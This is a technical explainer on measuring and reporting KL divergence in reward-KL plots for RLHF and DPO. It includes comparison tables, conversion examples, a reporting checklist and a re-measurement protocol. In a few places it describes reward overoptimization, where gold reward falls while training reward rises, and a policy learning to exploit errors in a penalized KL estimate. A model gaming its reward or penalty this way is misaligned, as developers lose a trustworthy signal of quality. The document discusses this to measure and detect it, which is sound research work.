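| Reference model | GPT-3, fine-tuned on demonstrations | 6B for summaries; 1B and 6B for dialogue | GPT-2 large, fine-tuned | GPT-2, fine-tuned | 1B for summaries; Zephyr-7B for safety |
| Task | following instructions | summaries; dialogue | positive film reviews | positive film reviews | summaries; safe answers |
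| Test prompts | not stated | 200; 280 | 512 | 512 | – |
| Responses per prompt | not stated for PPO | not stated | 4 | 4,000 | 10,000 for the theoretical limit |
| Temperature | not stated | not stated | 0.8 | – | not stated |
| Top-p | not stated | not stated | not stated | – | – |
| Maximum length | – | not stated | 512 tokens | – | – |
| Estimator | formula for best-of-n; not stated for PPO | not stated | k1 | several, compared | reweighting for the limit |
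| Sum or per-token mean | sum | sum | sum | sum | sum |
| Horizontal axis | KL on a square-root scale | KL | KL | KL | KL |
| Intervals | not stated | not stated | not stated | standard deviations over repeats | for the limit only |

The setups from 2022 and 2023 are outdated, and even the newest paper uses models that are small by 2026 standards. The table is more useful as a record of what papers report, and it shows no clear improvement over time.

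Of the papers in the table, the one by Ji and colleagues describes its reward-KL plot most fully. They divide the language model's logits by 0.8 in all experiments, but don't say explicitly whether they also do this when computing the log-probabilities for the KL. If they don't, they plotted the mismatched average from the temperature section. Wu and colleagues give a temperature of 1.0, but only for a separate test in which they compared the models' responses directly.

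The prompt counts also give a rough idea of precision. If log-ratios varied as much as in the film-review example, the standard error would be 0.33 nats for 200 prompts with one response each and 0.15 nats for 512 prompts with four responses each.

Reward scales also differ. Gao and colleagues rescale the gold reward to a variance of 1. Ji and colleagues use the log-odds from a sentiment classifier, and Wu and colleagues use the raw output of a reward model, which is below zero even for their best dialogue policy. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) study DPO and two related methods in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. Their vertical axis shows how often GPT-4 prefers the tuned model's summary to the one in the dataset.

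### What arithmetic can convert

Some differences disappear with a calculation. For others, the experimenter needs the original responses or has to draw new ones.

| Difference | What the conversion needs |
|---|---|
| Nats or bits | multiplying nats by 1.44 |
| KL or its square root | squaring the root |
| Sum or per-token mean | the mean response length and the averaging rule |
| Another reference model | the saved responses, scored under that model |
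| A lower maximum length | the saved log-ratio of every token |
| A higher maximum length | new responses |
| Another temperature | new responses, or reweighting in principle |
| Top-p or top-k turned off | new responses |
| Other prompts | new responses |

In an appendix, Wu and colleagues give the KL per response, the KL per token and the average number of tokens for the same dialogue models, so readers can check a conversion from sum to mean.

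| | P3O | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL per response | 9.83 | 12.01 | 7.02 |
| Tokens per response | 80.46 | 88.84 | 109.03 |
| First row divided by second | 0.122 | 0.135 | 0.064 |
| Published KL per token | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.06 |

Dividing the total log-ratio by the total number of tokens gives values that match the published ones to two decimals. The other averaging rule would require the length and log-ratio of each response.

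Converting KL per token to KL per response is less precise. A published value of 0.06 nats per token could have been rounded from anything between 0.055 and 0.065, so with 109 tokens per response, the KL per response could be from 6.0 to 7.1 nats.

Converting between per-response and per-token KL also changes the ratio between methods. DPO's KL is 1.7 times PPO's per response but 2.1 times per token, because PPO's responses are longer. With other response lengths, the conversion could reverse the order of two methods.

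Gao and colleagues write their formulas in terms of d = √KL because KL behaves like a squared distance, but their plots show KL on a square-root scale. A reader has to check whether the numbers on an axis are values of KL or of d. At d = 3 the KL is 9 nats, and an error of 0.1 in reading d becomes an error of about 0.6 nats in KL. Squaring d doesn't recover the average KL if someone took the root for each prompt before averaging. For two prompts with KL values of 1 and 25 nats, the average KL is 13 nats, but the average root is 3, which squares to 9.

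The choice of axis also affects a curve's shape. Gao and colleagues found that the reward used for training eventually grows roughly in proportion to √KL, while Wu and colleagues fitted straight lines against KL. The two findings may be compatible, since a square-root curve is nearly straight over a narrow range. Between 4 and 9 nats, it differs from a straight line by at most about 2%.

### Conversions that need new samples

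Suppose a paper reports a KL divergence of 10 nats with both models at temperature 0.8, and a reader wants the value at temperature 1. Two pairs of models could each choose between two tokens at each of 200 positions. Tuning moves the probabilities from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.626, 0.374) in the first pair, and from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.99, 0.01) in the second.

| | First pair | Second pair |
|---|---|---|
| KL with both models at 0.8 | 9.8 | 9.9 |
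| KL with both models at 1 | 6.4 | 14.3 |

Both pairs would appear in the paper with a KL of about 10 nats, although the second pair's KL at temperature 1 is more than twice the first's. Converting to temperature 1 lowers the first pair's value and raises the second's, so a reader can't tell from the published number even which direction to correct it.

Changing the reference model causes a similar problem, because KL values from successive training stages don't sum to the final policy's KL from the original model. Suppose supervised fine-tuning moves two token probabilities from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.8, 0.2), and reinforcement learning moves them back. The final policy's KL is then 0.22 nats per token from the fine-tuned model and zero from the original. An experimenter who has the final policy's responses can switch references by averaging log(old reference/new reference) over those responses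 and adding the result to the KL, but a reader can't do this with only the published KL.

### The advice to keep KL between 0 and 10

Hugging Face's *Training FAQ* for TRL (2024 copy) recommends a KL between 0 and 10. The lower limit is sound, since a clearly negative average is a sign of an error, but the upper limit is harder to justify as a general rule.

Differences in response length make KL values hard to compare between papers, as the section on length limits showed. In the dialogue experiment by Wu and colleagues, P3O's KL of 9.83 nats is just inside the range and DPO's 12.01 is outside it. At P3O's rate of 0.122 nats per token, a response would pass 10 nats after 82 tokens and reach 49 nats after 400.

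The limit also means different things for different methods. Gao and colleagues drew up to 60,000 candidates per prompt for best-of-n, which corresponds to about 10 nats. Almost nobody would generate that many in practice, so best-of-n almost always stays within the limit. Gao and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning with PPO used far more KL than best-of-n, both to improve the gold reward and to reach the point where that reward starts to fall. A KL of 10 nats is therefore extreme for best-of-n but may be moderate for PPO.

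Model size may matter too, though the evidence is mixed. Gao and colleagues found that policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold reward at almost the same KL. In 2024 experiments by Rafailov and colleagues, the smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, reached much higher KL values than the larger ones under the same training constraints, and its quality began to fall almost immediately. The results may differ because methods such as DPO use the policy as an implicit reward model, so a smaller policy also means a weaker reward model. Gao and colleagues kept the reward model fixed when they changed the size of the policy.

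Instead of using the rule, a developer can measure a KL limit on the task at hand by saving checkpoints throughout training, judging their responses with something other than the training reward, and noting the KL at which quality starts to fall. The checkpoints should start early, because Rafailov and colleagues found that runs with a looser KL constraint were often at their best after a quarter of one pass through the data. The limit applies only to the decoding settings, prompts and maximum length used to measure it.

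### Different behavior at the same KL

Models with equal KL values may behave very differently, even when the measurement settings are identical. In *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024) make this objection to KL as a measure of side effects. They doubt that controlling KL keeps other attributes unchanged when developers improve one, such as helpfulness. In their dialogue experiments, response length varied widely between models without a matching difference in estimated KL.

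They also argue that KL is extremely difficult to estimate from a finite sample because responses have so many dimensions. If training penalizes the estimate, the policy may learn to exploit errors in the estimate.

#### Why length can change at little cost

A large change in response length can add little to the KL, even when the KL is measured exactly. Suppose the reference model ends its response with a probability of 1% at every position, which gives an average length of 100 tokens. Tuning halves this probability and changes nothing else. The average length doubles to 200 tokens, but the sequence-level KL is only 0.31 nats. Sampling error could easily hide a difference of that size on a plot where models have KL values of 5 or 10 nats.

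The KL is small because the reference model already produces many long responses. If its lengths instead followed a normal distribution with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, moving the mean to 200 would give a KL of 12.5 nats. KL is therefore high when the tuned model often does something the reference model rarely did, whether or not a user would notice the change.

The same reasoning shows how widely policies can differ at a given KL. If a behavior occurs in a fraction p of the reference model's responses, a policy can exhibit it in every response with a KL of log(1/p) nats. A KL of 10 nats is therefore enough to make a behavior that occurred once in 22,000 responses occur in all of them. Two policies with that KL could each have adopted a different rare behavior and have nothing in common.

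Ranking models by response length can give a different order from ranking them by KL. Among the dialogue models trained by Wu and colleagues, P3O had the shortest responses, averaging 80 tokens compared with 113 for the untuned model, but DPO had the highest KL.

Rafailov and colleagues found a closer connection between length and log-ratios within a single model. In their linear regressions of each response's log-ratio on its length, length explained more of the variation in smaller models and in models with a tighter KL budget. Gui and colleagues compared averages between models, so the two findings are compatible. The regression takes little extra work because it uses data from the KL measurement, and it can show that a model has learned mainly to write longer or shorter responses.

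#### Why researchers keep the axis

KL requires no human labels and summarizes the whole distribution of responses in a single number. When the reward is known, researchers can also compare their results with the best possible curve of reward against KL.

Within one training method, reward and win rate also follow regular trends with KL. Gao and colleagues chose a formula for best-of-n using data from up to 1,000 candidates, or about 6 nats, and it predicted the gold reward well up to 60,000 candidates. Rafailov and colleagues found that the corresponding formula for reinforcement learning, d(α − β log d), where d = √KL and α and β are fitted constants, also described their win rates. Its error was half that of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in √KL did about as well, so the evidence supports the square-root scale more than the exact formula.

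A very low KL also guarantees that no behavior's probability has changed much. At 0.01 nats, the change is at most about 7 percentage points, by the bound that Luo and colleagues use for the loss of reward. The bound excludes very little at the KL values on most reward-KL plots.

There is weak evidence that KL can reflect harm to a model's responses that the reward doesn't measure. Wu and colleagues found that DPO won 49.5% of comparisons with P3O according to the reward model, but only 45.4% according to GPT-4, and they suggest that DPO's higher KL may have hurt its responses. If the test used 280 prompts, the standard error is about 3 percentage points, so 45.4% is only about 1.5 standard errors below an even split.

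#### A common scale for reward

Gui and colleagues also measure the win rate, the probability that a policy's response has a higher reward than one from the reference model. This is useful for comparing papers because the highest possible win rate at each KL is the same for every model, prompt and reward function, provided no single response has a noticeable probability. Best-of-n wins n/(n + 1) of the comparisons, which is always within one percentage point of the maximum at the same KL. Best-of-8, for example, wins 88.9% at about 1.2 nats.

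Two papers that use different reward models can therefore both plot the win rate over the reference model and compare their results with the same curve. The win rate has to be against the reference model, so this doesn't work for the summarization results from Rafailov and colleagues, who used GPT-4 to compare model outputs with summaries from the dataset.

GPT-4 preferred P3O's responses to the untuned model's 69.3% of the time. If GPT-4 ranked responses consistently, a policy optimized for its preferences could reach that win rate at a KL of about 0.24 nats, whereas P3O's KL was 9.83. Some gap is expected because Wu and colleagues trained P3O on a different reward, but its size suggests that most of the KL came from changes that didn't make GPT-4 more likely to prefer the responses.

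#### What better measurement can fix

The estimation problem is less severe than Gui and colleagues suggest. The experimenter can compute the exact probability of each sampled response under both models, and so only has to estimate an average. The precision of that estimate depends on how much the log-ratios vary, not on the number of possible responses. In the film-review example, 512 prompts with one response each gave a standard error of about 0.2 nats. Matching the sampler to the scorer and using the Rao-Blackwellized estimator improve the estimate further. Heavy tails are still a problem. So is training that rewards the policy for exploiting errors in the estimate, though an independent measurement after training can reveal this.

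Even when KL is measured exactly, two policies with equal KL can still differ in length, tone or accuracy, so a paper has to measure these directly. Average length is the easiest to add, and a benchmark of abilities that the tuning didn't target is more useful than a more precise KL estimate. Gao and colleagues also plot gold reward against the reward used for training, and PPO and best-of-n look much more alike on that plot than when gold reward is plotted against KL. It's a good second plot for comparing methods that use KL very differently.

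### A reporting checklist

A reward-KL plot needs the following details, most of which fit in one table in an appendix.

1. **Models:** the exact policy and reference checkpoints, and the direction of the KL.
2. **Prompts:** their source, number and length, whether training used them, and how the average weights them.
3. **Responses:** the number per prompt, and whether the KL and the reward come from the same ones.
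4. **Temperature:** the values for sampling, for scoring each model and for measuring reward.
5. **Truncation:** top-p, top-k and the order in which the software applies them.
6. **Length limits:** the minimum and maximum, and the share of responses that reached the maximum.
7. **Software:** the programs that generated and scored the text, and the average difference between their log-probabilities.
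8. **Estimator:** its formula, and whether it works on tokens or whole responses.
9. **Units:** the sequence-level KL in nats, with the mean response length for each model.
10. **Reward:** the reward function, its zero point and scale, and the win rate against the reference model.
11. **Uncertainty:** an interval for both axes, with a statement of whether it covers prompts, responses and training runs.
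12. **Selection:** the number of runs and checkpoints, and the rule for choosing which ones to plot.

A paper should provide the numbers behind the plot as a file, because reading values from a graph adds error. If the team also releases the responses with the log-ratio of every token, readers can recompute the KL divergence with a shorter length limit or another reference model.

### Comparing two papers' models

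When the checkpoints are public, measuring both models again is usually better than trying to reconcile two published values.

1. Download both policies and their reference models. The comparison is simplest if both started from the same reference. If they didn't, each KL describes the distance from a different starting point, and the results should say so.

2. Reproduce one published value for each model under its original settings, as far as the paper gives them. A large disagreement may mean that the released checkpoint isn't the one in the plot.

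3. Choose one set of prompts that neither team used for training, from a task that both models should handle.

4. Generate responses from both policies with the same software, at temperature 1, without truncation and with the same high maximum length. If the models expect different chat formats, use each model's own format for both the policy and its reference.

5. Score every response under the policy that produced it and under that policy's reference model, and compute both the Rao-Blackwellized estimate and k1.

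6. Measure the reward on the same responses, preferably with a reward model that neither team trained on. Draw responses from the reference models as well, so that both win rates are available.

7. For each prompt, subtract one model's KL from the other's, and do the same for reward. Report the average differences with their standard errors, along with each model's own values and mean response length.

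In the film-review example, with a correlation of 0.8 between the two models' true KL values, 500 prompts with one response each give a standard error of 0.24 nats for the difference in KL. That sample is large enough to detect a gap like the 2.18 nats between P3O and DPO, but too small to separate two models 0.3 nats apart. The adjustment for unequal KL from the previous section then gives the difference in reward at the same KL.

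The result applies to the two released models. A claim about the training methods requires running both methods again from the same reference model, with equal tuning budgets and several seeds for each.
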